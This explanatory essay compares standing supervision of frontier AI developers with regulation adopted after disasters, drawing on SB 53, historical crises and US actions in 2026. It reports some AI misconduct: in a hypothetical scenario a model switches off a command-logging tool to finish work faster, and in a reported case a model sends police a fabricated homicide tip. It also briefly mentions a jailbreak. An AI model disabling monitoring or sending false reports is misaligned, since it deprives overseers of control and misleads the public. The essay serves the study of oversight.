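# Ongoing oversight of advanced AI development compared with regulation triggered by events

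## What separates ongoing oversight from regulation triggered by events?

Oversight of advanced AI development means checking how companies build the most capable AI systems and stepping in when the danger to the public is too great. With ongoing oversight, a standing body checks the companies whether or not anything has gone wrong. With event-driven regulation, the government adopts rules or orders in response to a particular shock, such as an accident, a scandal or a model with alarming new abilities, and these measures are often temporary.

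Both approaches respond to what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, calls an evidence dilemma. The technology changes so quickly that early rules may lock in policies that do not work, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. A government that waits for an event does not have to search for evidence, but sometimes that evidence is damage that has already happened. A standing overseer actively collects evidence, which costs money and intrudes on companies that may have done nothing wrong.

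The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Lawmakers usually identify them by computing power because it can be measured. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The FRONTIER bill in the US Congress uses the same computing threshold, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill.

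A developer first plans how large a model will be, what data it will learn from and how much computing power to use. The training run, in which the model learns, then lasts weeks or months. Next, the company usually puts the model to work within its own organisation, a stage Kwon and Casper (2026) call internal deployment in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The company then releases the model to customers and continues to update it. Companies plan their precautions around similar stages. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

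The choice between the two kinds of oversight matters most before release, when outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Once a model is on sale, customers, researchers, journalists and rivals notice what it does. Kwon and Casper point out that staff often use versions of a model with fewer safeguards than customers get, and that the company may let these versions change its code or launch new training runs.

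### Trigger and duration

Arguments about AI oversight often confuse what triggers the overseer to act with how long the arrangement lasts. The trigger may be a scheduled date, a constant flow of data, a release or an incident, and the arrangement may be standing or temporary. Any of these triggers can go with either duration.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police patrol" oversight, in which the US Congress looks for misconduct in federal agencies, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which it relies on outsiders to report misconduct. Fire alarms are still a deliberate form of oversight, since someone has set up the system and someone is responsible for responding. A law that requires companies to report accidents works this way, because the arrangement is permanent even though an incident triggers it. This differs from a government writing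 its first rules after an accident. Fire alarm oversight also depends on people close enough to notice a problem, and during internal deployment those people are usually only the company's own employees.

Conversely, a short-lived rule can require constant reporting. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report on training and security "on an ongoing basis", according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

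Mixed forms are common. In June 2026 a White House order set up a voluntary 30-day government review of very capable models before release, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The think tank Center for American Progress traces the order to Anthropic's development of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. So an event led to the scheme, but model releases trigger its reviews. One law, SB 53, requires a public report at each release, a summary of the risks from internal use every three months (or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets), and a report within 15 days of discovering a serious incident. Anthropic's own publications follow much the same pattern. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists a "system card" with each release, a risk report every three to six months, and separate reports on model behaviour in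 between.

A trigger can also occur during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI had already paused such training for two weeks while staff strengthened their research environments and extended their monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

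A permanent agency may still oversee little of a model's development and use. It could have its own building, a secure budget and several hundred staff, yet examine each model only in the month before launch. It would then know nothing about the training run or the model's months of internal use unless the developer volunteered the information.

### Supervision

Writing a rule and checking that companies obey it are separate jobs. Victor Frimpong's study of five supervisory regimes starts from this distinction; its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most proposals for ongoing oversight concern the checking, and the legal scholar Peter Wills offers the fullest theory of how it might work for AI.

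In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision by two elements. Officials have rights to information well beyond the published record. They can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level, all without opening a formal investigation. They also have discretion over how to act on what they learn. A supervisor might begin with informal advice, then ask for a change in practice, then delay a launch.

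Under Wills's scheme, the law would bar companies from certain AI activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless they had submitted to supervision. Approval regulation keeps a product off the market until a regulator has passed it, whereas a supervised company would accept the supervisor once and then continue its work, sending regular reports and answering questions. At first the supervisors would mostly spread good safety practice from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could require modifications or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

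Supervision is appealing partly because it lets officials build expertise and get early warning while holding off on rigid rules that may be out of date in a year. But it also gives them a lot of power. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues that supervision is justified only if no other approach to regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the dangers of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can achieve it, and he concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

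The necessity condition is the hardest of these to establish, because it is a claim about every alternative. California is trying one alternative with SB 53, under which companies write their own safety frameworks and disclose evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a role for government bodies in verifying what the companies say. But Kwon and Casper note that the state receives summaries of internal risks rather than the test data behind them, and they find no mechanism for independent verification in the law. If they are right, SB 53 as written does not refute Wills, though a stronger version of the same idea might. Wills also acknowledges drawbacks to ongoing oversight. Companies may not know how to comply with a standard that depends partly on an official's judgement, overzealous supervisors could hold back useful products, and officials who hold a developer's secrets become a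 target for hackers. Officials may also grow too deferential to the firms they watch.

Michael Bennett builds on Wills in an essay on what he calls dedicated continuous supervision. He treats continuity as a matter of degree, which increases as companies report more often, software reads data from their systems in real time, supervisors make unscheduled enquiries, and the two sides meet regularly. In practice, supervisors do light monitoring all the time and examine particular subjects in more depth at intervals. Dedication means that some staff work on a single company long enough to know its systems and people. Bennett does not think they need to be based at the company, as nuclear inspectors are at power plants; bank supervisors do much of their work remotely.

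Ongoing oversight suits a law that attaches to companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A developer may replace a model within months, but the company and its practices remain.

Such attention is expensive, and Bennett finds the full package only in nuclear power and finance. From those two industries he draws five conditions for using it:

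- Companies have reason to game predictable checks. He admits he is unsure which features of an industry make this worse, but the money at stake in AI is an obvious incentive.
- The companies are complex and opaque. In AI even the developers understand their product poorly.
- Safety can deteriorate quickly, so that a disaster could develop between two scheduled inspections.
- Accidents would be very costly. Bennett takes it as given that AI risks are at least of the same order as those in finance and nuclear power.
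- There are few firms to watch. He counts between three and six US companies at the frontier, and allows that the number may grow as capabilities become cheaper to reproduce.

The first three conditions make close supervision desirable, and the last two make it affordable. Bennett acknowledges a weakness in the method: a regime may exist for political reasons, such as public fear of nuclear accidents, rather than because it was the best design. His conditions are therefore better evidence of where governments have been willing to pay for close supervision than of where it prevents harm. Someone who doubts the fourth condition and thinks catastrophic AI risk is remote has little reason to accept the expense.

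Direct supervision of AI companies may arrive first through financial regulation. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that in December 2026 European financial officials discussed bringing specialist AI developers under the rules that keep banks' technology running. The officials are worried about the financial industry's dependence on outside suppliers, a much narrower concern than the risks Wills and Bennett have in mind.

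### One model, from January to October

Suppose a company begins training a model in January, starts using it internally in June and releases it in October. In early July, the model is helping to write software and, to finish a task sooner, switches off a tool that records its commands. An engineer notices on 10 July and turns the tool back on. Nobody outside the company is affected.

| What sets the overseer to work | First contact with the model | Knowledge of the July fault |
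|---|---|---|
| A release | October, or September with a 30-day review | Only if the company mentions it or tests reproduce it |
| An incident | When a report arrives, perhaps never | By 25 July under a 15-day rule, if the fault meets the legal definition |
| A calendar (a report each quarter) | End of June | End of September, if the company includes it |
| A continuous flow of information | Before training starts in January | Within days, if the flow covers internal use |

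If regulation is triggered by release, officials examine a model that the company has probably retrained since July. Their tests may find nothing wrong, and the most informative record of the fault is in the company's files. By then the company has also used the model internally for four months, perhaps to help develop its successor.

A rule triggered by incidents applies only to events that meet its definition of an incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July fault comes closest to the fourth kind. But the company makes the first judgement, and it could reasonably argue that the model switched the tool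 off openly, or that the risk of catastrophe was no greater afterwards. A broader definition would cover the July fault, but also many trivial ones.

A continuous overseer would already know which model was in use and what it had permission to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during both training and internal deployment, so the data for such oversight exists. An official with access to it could ask, before the end of July, whether the model had behaved this way during training and whether it had touched any other safety tool. But supervisors depend on companies to select and organise what they pass on, as Bennett concedes, and one alert among thousands is easy to miss.

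A real case from 2026 followed a similar timetable. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model already on the market, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during an automated test. Anthropic made this public on 9 October, 83 days later. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A review at release would have come too early to catch the tip, and the episode fits none of SB 53's four categories. Anthropic, whose test it was, or an overseer reading the test records could have found the tip in July.

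## What does regulation written after a disaster achieve?

A medicine that kills a hundred people can change the law within months, but a false tip that police file as spam rarely leads to a new law. A government without ongoing oversight of AI depends on disasters to learn when to act and what to fix.

### Why disasters lead to laws

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon describes three largely separate processes. Officials and the public notice problems. Specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years before anyone with power takes an interest. Elections and changes in public mood alter what politicians will support. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens for a short time, and advocates present their existing proposals as solutions to the current problem.

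Disasters often create opportunities to pass regulation. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls such disasters focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm is concentrated in one place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. An oil spill easily meets this definition, but many AI failures do not, because the developer finds out first and may say nothing for months, or because the harm is spread thinly over millions of users. A government that chooses its priorities in response to focusing events will tend to neglect slow or hidden harm, however large.

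Legislatures do not always need a crisis to pass laws. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, ranked US financial statutes by importance, using citation methods like those behind search engines, and checked whether the major ones followed crises. The pattern was strong for securities laws but much weaker for banking laws. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) likewise attributes financial laws to a wide range of events. A crisis also does not guarantee a serious response. The book *Policy Shock*, which Edward Balleisen and three colleagues edited in 2017, compares reactions to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. These reactions range from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies.

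### Four disasters and their aftermath

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the mixture's flavour and appearance but not its safety, and the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require safety tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the company had mislabelled it as an "elixir", a term for medicines containing alcohol.

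President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. Reformers had been trying to replace the 1906 law since 1933. The deaths revived their stalled bill and led Congress to add a requirement that manufacturers submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. That requirement still exists, but at first a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within a set period, usually 60 days. Congress did not require explicit approval, or proof that a drug worked, until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

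The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 melted part of a reactor core but killed nobody at the time. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry within two weeks, and it reported in October. The nuclear industry set up its own safety institute in December. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted no new operating licences for about eleven months and published a long plan of reforms in May 1980. In June 1980, 15 months after the accident, Congress made new licences conditional on emergency planning.

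A standing regulator, the NRC, had existed since 1975, before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Nobody passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake 18 months later.

The financial crisis led to a much larger law, but more slowly. Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months later, on 21 July 2010. The act set up a council to watch for risks to the whole financial system and a bureau to protect consumers, but it left much of the detail for later. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano reports in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that the 848-page act required 400 sets of rules and 87 studies,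 and that regulators had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary.

Regulators and Congress soon weakened parts of the Dodd-Frank Act. Coffee (2018) reports in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* that regulators never adopted the act's planned rules on bankers' incentive pay and loosened its limits on banks' trading for their own profit. Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically came under the closest regulation, from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks the first figure was probably too low and the second may be too high. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023, though it is uncertain whether the old threshold would have saved it.

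The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010 killed eleven people and caused a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Within a month the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service, which had leased drilling sites, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules. By October 2011 these jobs were split among three offices, and leasing and safety were still separate more than a decade later. The Interior Department also suspended deepwater drilling in late May 2010. A federal judge blocked the suspension in June, and Salazar issued a new version in July, which he lifted on 12 October. Congress never passed a comprehensive law on drilling safety, so officials made most of the reforms using powers they already had.

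The drilling ban and the pause in nuclear licensing, which were explicitly temporary, ended within a year. The new organisations and the duty to show that a drug is safe lasted much longer. Four famous disasters cannot establish a general rule, especially since people tend to remember the ones that left institutions behind. But they show that standing oversight often begins or grows in response to an event. The dispute over AI is therefore partly about whether governments should build such oversight before a disaster, rather than afterwards as they often have.

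### Should crisis laws expire?

Romano thinks that after a crisis, legislators must be seen to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt ready-made proposals, often designed for other problems. For example, after a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made auditors vouch for companies' internal financial controls, a requirement Congress had copied from a 1991 banking law. According to Romano, nobody analysed whether the requirement suited public companies of every size.

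Such mistakes are hard to undo, because both chambers and the president must agree to a repeal, or a large majority must override a veto. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from the auditing requirement. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) quotes Michael Oxley, one of the act's sponsors, admitting that, given another chance, he would have allowed small and medium-sized companies more flexibility.

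Romano therefore wants crisis laws to carry a sunset clause, a provision that ends them on a set date unless Congress renews them. She suggests five to six years, by which time the causes of the crisis should be clearer. To keep renewal from becoming a formality, she wants the original law to state how to judge its success, pay for a review by independent experts, and force a vote on their recommendation if congressional committees do nothing. She also wants to let regulators grant exemptions so they can test different rules on a small scale.

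Coffee (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that a small, well-funded industry normally beats a large, scattered public because each member of the public has too little at stake to organise. A crisis briefly reverses this. Once the public loses interest, the industry regains its advantage, and hesitant implementation, weak enforcement and partial repeal follow. He calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". On this view, Congress has to legislate while people are angry, even if the law has flaws, because it will not get another chance until the next crisis. A sunset clause would let the industry end the law on a set date just by blocking its renewal.

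Romano replies that investors have powerful friends even when there is no crisis, including unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers, and that businesses often disagree with one another. A vote on renewal would take place in public, whereas industries usually weaken rules through technical negotiations that few people follow. She also accuses Coffee of inconsistency for expecting regulators both to repair bad provisions and to concede good ones to industry. But both can happen, because an industry lobbies against the rules that cost it most, and some of those are useless and others valuable.

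Dodd-Frank supports Coffee on one point, because being permanent gave it little protection from its opponents, who weakened it within eight years. Sarbanes-Oxley supports Romano, because an expensive error in it survived for years after the law's sponsor had recognised the mistake. The record of sunset clauses is mixed. Romano cites the reviews of state agencies that 35 states introduced in the late 1970s. The limited research on these reviews is mostly favourable, and although some agencies closed, no major one did.

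Congress renewed most of the expiring surveillance powers in the Patriot Act in 2006, after intense debate, but let a temporary ban on certain assault weapons lapse (Gersen 2007, *Temporary Legislation*). Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset provisions, which make a law expire unless lawmakers renew it, tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

Gersen argues that temporary laws are best suited to newly recognised risks, because early information is poor and people tend to overestimate dangers that are vivid or recent. A law that expires lets Congress respond without committing itself for decades. It also forces companies to return to the same legislators, who can punish them for earlier misleading claims. This would be useful in AI, where developers know far more than officials. However, he warns that legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary. He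 also notes that the public may demand too little protection before a danger materialises, in which case a rush to legislate afterwards may correct an earlier mistake.

An AI law could apply sunset clauses only to technical requirements, such as which tests a developer must run, because these go out of date quickly. Those requirements could expire every few years, while the duty to report and the body that reads the reports would stay in place. That body would be well placed to advise on renewal. This would not remove Coffee's worry, since the industry could still lobby against each new set of tests, but the industry would gain less from letting the old ones expire.

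### The case for waiting on AI

Laws written before anyone has seen a crisis may contain worse mistakes than laws written in haste after one. Romano gives an example of early, expert regulation that went wrong. Central bankers and supervisors negotiated the international Basel II rules on bank capital over about six years, without an immediate crisis or much press attention. The rules relied on banks' own estimates of risk. In her view, they also encouraged banks across the world to hold the same mortgage-related assets, which turned a problem in the American housing market into a global one.

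AI rules could go wrong in similar ways. A law that identifies dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them will miss a model that reaches the same ability with less. Rules about processes are also hard to write. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the technology analyst Ben Lorica (2026) considers proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces further improvements. He asks whether a coding agent that improves part of a training system would count, and says he is unsure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition.

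Regulation can also protect the companies it is meant to restrain. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over billions of dollars in revenue, while a small competitor may have to delay its product or give up. Even Coffee accepts that the Sarbanes-Oxley auditing rule had this problem. Lawmakers can exempt small developers from the heavier duties, as SB 53 does, but a small company could then train a hazardous model without having to meet those duties.

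A more direct argument is that laws against fraud, negligence and unsafe products already apply to AI, and that governments should find out where these laws fail before adding to them. Chisholm makes this case in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (2026). In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout writes that AI companies have themselves asked for a special regulator, along with immunity from collusion laws and the removal of state rules. If she is right, a new AI agency could leave companies less constrained than they are now.

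Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that relying on old laws creates problems that grow over time. They compare this reliance to the quick fixes programmers make to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They want Congress to set up a new expert agency. Existing law is also limited before an AI system is released. A customer can sue over a faulty product, but there is no customer during internal deployment, and courts normally become involved only after someone has been harmed.

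States can also adopt new rules of their own while the federal government waits. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of regulation is costly and self-defeating and that a single federal law should replace it. Someone who shares that view has a reason to want Congress to act sooner.

The best alternative to early rules may be resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI risk. They take AI's potential seriously but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. If so, officials will have time to observe problems as they appear. Patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping manual controls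 in power stations would also help against models that no domestic regulator can reach, such as foreign ones or those anyone can download.

Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) argues that safety concerns are a major reason AI is adopted slowly in fields where errors are dangerous. One of its examples is a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but, in hospitals, missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Hospitals could discover these failures and stop using the tool. But frontier developers can give a new model access to their own code and training systems before any other organisation adopts it, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection at that stage.

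Government restraint in other areas will not by itself produce resilience. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that adoption of AI in US critical infrastructure is already outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Resilience is also compatible with oversight. Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad range of defences, and an overseer who knows what the next model can do could tell hospitals and power companies what to prepare for.

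### Irreversible harm and speed

Society can learn from a disaster only if it survives in a condition to do so. After each of the four cases above, the industry was still there to regulate and officials could reconstruct what had happened. Congress can repeal a bad law, though slowly, but it cannot recall a stolen model that criminals have copied or undo an engineered pandemic. People who think AI might cause harm on that scale have a strong reason to accept precautions that may prove unnecessary. The argument holds only if the danger is plausible as well as terrible, since otherwise it would justify any restriction on any technology.

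The speed of AI development also makes it more dangerous to wait for a disaster. The drug law took eight months and Dodd-Frank took 22, not counting the years spent writing its detailed rules. A frontier developer could train and release several models in that time. Even cautious early steps may be too slow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for starting with transparency laws and using the evidence they produce to design stricter ones later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls this approach dangerously naive, given Amodei's own estimate that powerful AI is one or two years away.

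Rules become outdated sooner when AI develops fast. This is a reason to prefer arrangements that officials can adjust quickly over either detailed early rules or a slow response after a disaster.

### Building capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose a middle course in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is a real possibility within about ten years. They expect its benefits to exceed its risks but consider the best way to govern it very uncertain. Their central assumption is that a government cannot recruit experts, build secure systems and learn to interpret evidence in the few weeks after an alarming discovery.

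Their proposals include reporting requirements, protection for employees who reveal dangers, secure ways to share information with allied governments, and government capacity to test models before release. They also want regulators to be able to update legal definitions without returning to the legislature. They say this would burden companies negligibly, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. In *Import AI 473*, Clark summarises similar advice from the research organisation RAND, which wants the United States to spend money now to keep its strategic options open.

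The 1938 drug law supports this kind of preparation. Reformers had a bill in progress before the deaths, so Congress could adapt it to what had happened instead of starting from nothing. Even a sceptic may accept much of the package. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely and is cautious about new regulation, yet he supports security requirements for training, reports of serious incidents involving internal models, and meaningful access for independent testers. He also expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand the systems, which is a reason to start recruiting early.

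But the line between capacity and regulation is less clear than Winter and Bullock suggest. Their list includes mandatory testing, which could delay a release, and flexible definitions would let officials extend a law's reach without a vote. They also argue that, given the stakes, almost anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly will be worth doing. That reasoning could also justify strict rules. Their plan doesn't settle what evidence should be enough to move from preparation to regulation. Unless that is agreed in advance, even a well-informed government might wait for a disaster before regulating.

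### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose there is a probability *q* that AI development will produce a serious hazard over some period, and that the hazard will cause a loss of 200 if nobody catches it. The government has three options:

- It can wait, which costs nothing at first. The expected cost is 200*q*.
- It can monitor development at a cost of 2 and catch 70% of hazards in time. The remaining 30% still cause losses, so the expected cost is 2 + 60*q*.
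- It can impose full rules, which cost 10 and always prevent the loss.

| Probability of a hazard | Waiting | Monitoring | Full rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 40 | 14 | 10 |

Waiting and monitoring cost the same when 200*q* = 2 + 60*q*, which gives a probability of about 1.4%. Monitoring and full rules cost the same when 2 + 60*q* = 10, which gives about 13%. So waiting is cheapest below about 1.4%, monitoring between 1.4% and 13%, and full rules above that.

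The size of the loss matters most to people who disagree about catastrophe. If the loss is 2,000 instead of 200, both boundaries fall tenfold, and full rules become the cheapest option once the probability reaches 1.3%. Someone who believes AI could do irreversible damage on a huge scale will therefore support strict rules even if they think such damage is unlikely.

If monitoring catches 35% of hazards instead of 70%, it is the cheapest option only at probabilities between about 2.9% and 6.2%. If it catches less than 20%, it is never the cheapest, because it costs a fifth as much as full rules. The example also assumes that someone has the power to act on a warning and can do so at no cost, and it ignores false alarms.

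Basel II suggests that assuming full rules always work is just as generous. If full rules prevent 70% of losses or less, monitoring does at least as well for less money, so full rules are never the best choice.

Uncertainty about the probability is not reason enough to wait. Suppose officials think 0.5% and 20% are equally likely. The average is 10.25%, and at that probability waiting costs 20.5, full rules cost 10 and monitoring costs about 8. Monitoring may also show which figure is closer to the truth, so the government can later tighten its rules or stop paying for them.

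Waiting looks better if small accidents usually come before large ones, because the first loss would then be far below 200 and the government could regulate before the next accident. Three Mile Island was an early accident of this kind, with fairly small losses. The losses at Davis-Besse were smaller still, and the industry could have learned from that incident instead if someone had recognised its importance and made sure that other plants heard about it.

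## How did the US government respond to the AI events of 2026?

Between May and December 2026, the Trump administration took at least six steps to test frontier AI models, delay them or restrict research with them. The steps came after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, as Anthropic recalls in a later post about cryptography. Officials were responding to a company's account of its own model, which gave them a chance to act before the model did any damage.

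### Testing agreements and the June order

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements, which no law requires companies to sign, allow CAISI to evaluate the companies' models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which the parties had since renegotiated.

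CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, a product of President Biden's 2023 executive order, and continued under a new name after that order ended. Because it already had testers and contacts at two of the largest developers, it could expand its work within weeks of the Mythos announcement. This supports Winter and Bullock's advice to build capacity early. But the office's leadership was unstable. Its new director, Chris Fall, had replaced Collin Burns, whom officials had reportedly pushed out after four days.

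President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, about two months after the Mythos announcement. He gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework around it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The public may have to wait longer than these partners.

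The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and directed the government's personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Both measures would be useful whichever company's model caused the next alarm.

Trump included a clause in the executive order stating that nothing in its framework section authorises compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of AI models. The law and policy site Just Security points out that he could not lawfully have created such a scheme anyway without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, warns that companies that stay out of the framework may still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. It also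 finds continuity with 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary promises of safety testing.

The order responded to alarm over Mythos's ability to hack, so its classified test measures hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at deceiving its developer, or at helping someone design a pathogen, would not qualify on that test. Even so, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats the test as a basis for a workable mandatory regime, because such a regime would need a way to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

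In June, officials told CAISI, the government's AI-testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Nineteen days off the market

Ten days after the order, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

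The two sides disagree about what prompted the government to act. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way round its safeguards. He said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government knew about these before the launch and other public models could also find them. If Anthropic is right, officials already had the relevant information before the launch but became alarmed only after a demonstration.

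The administration did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. He finds that legal basis plausible but strained. The regulations apply most clearly when someone sends a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) abroad, but customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the administration could not have relied on a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the control list, because Trump's own officials had rescinded it in May 2025.

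Officials used an existing tool, as in Romano's account of crisis laws. The department had used similar letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Chips are shipped to a destination, but the seller of an online model may not know its users' nationalities, so an order about foreigners cut off Americans too. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign staff could have kept some of the researchers best able to repair the model from working on it.

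Officials eased the controls in late June by allowing a partial return of Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. General access began to return the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments in exchange for the lifting of the controls.

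The main advantage of this approach was speed. If Sacks's account is accurate, the government contained a dangerous product within hours, faster than any legislature could have. But the approach also harmed bystanders. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that every organisation building on the models discovered without warning that the government could cut off an important supplier, with no published criteria and no defined process for restoring access. Politics also made the decision harder to trust, because the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

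### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, when Anthropic's models were still under export controls. Instead, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told users that the government had requested this. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes.

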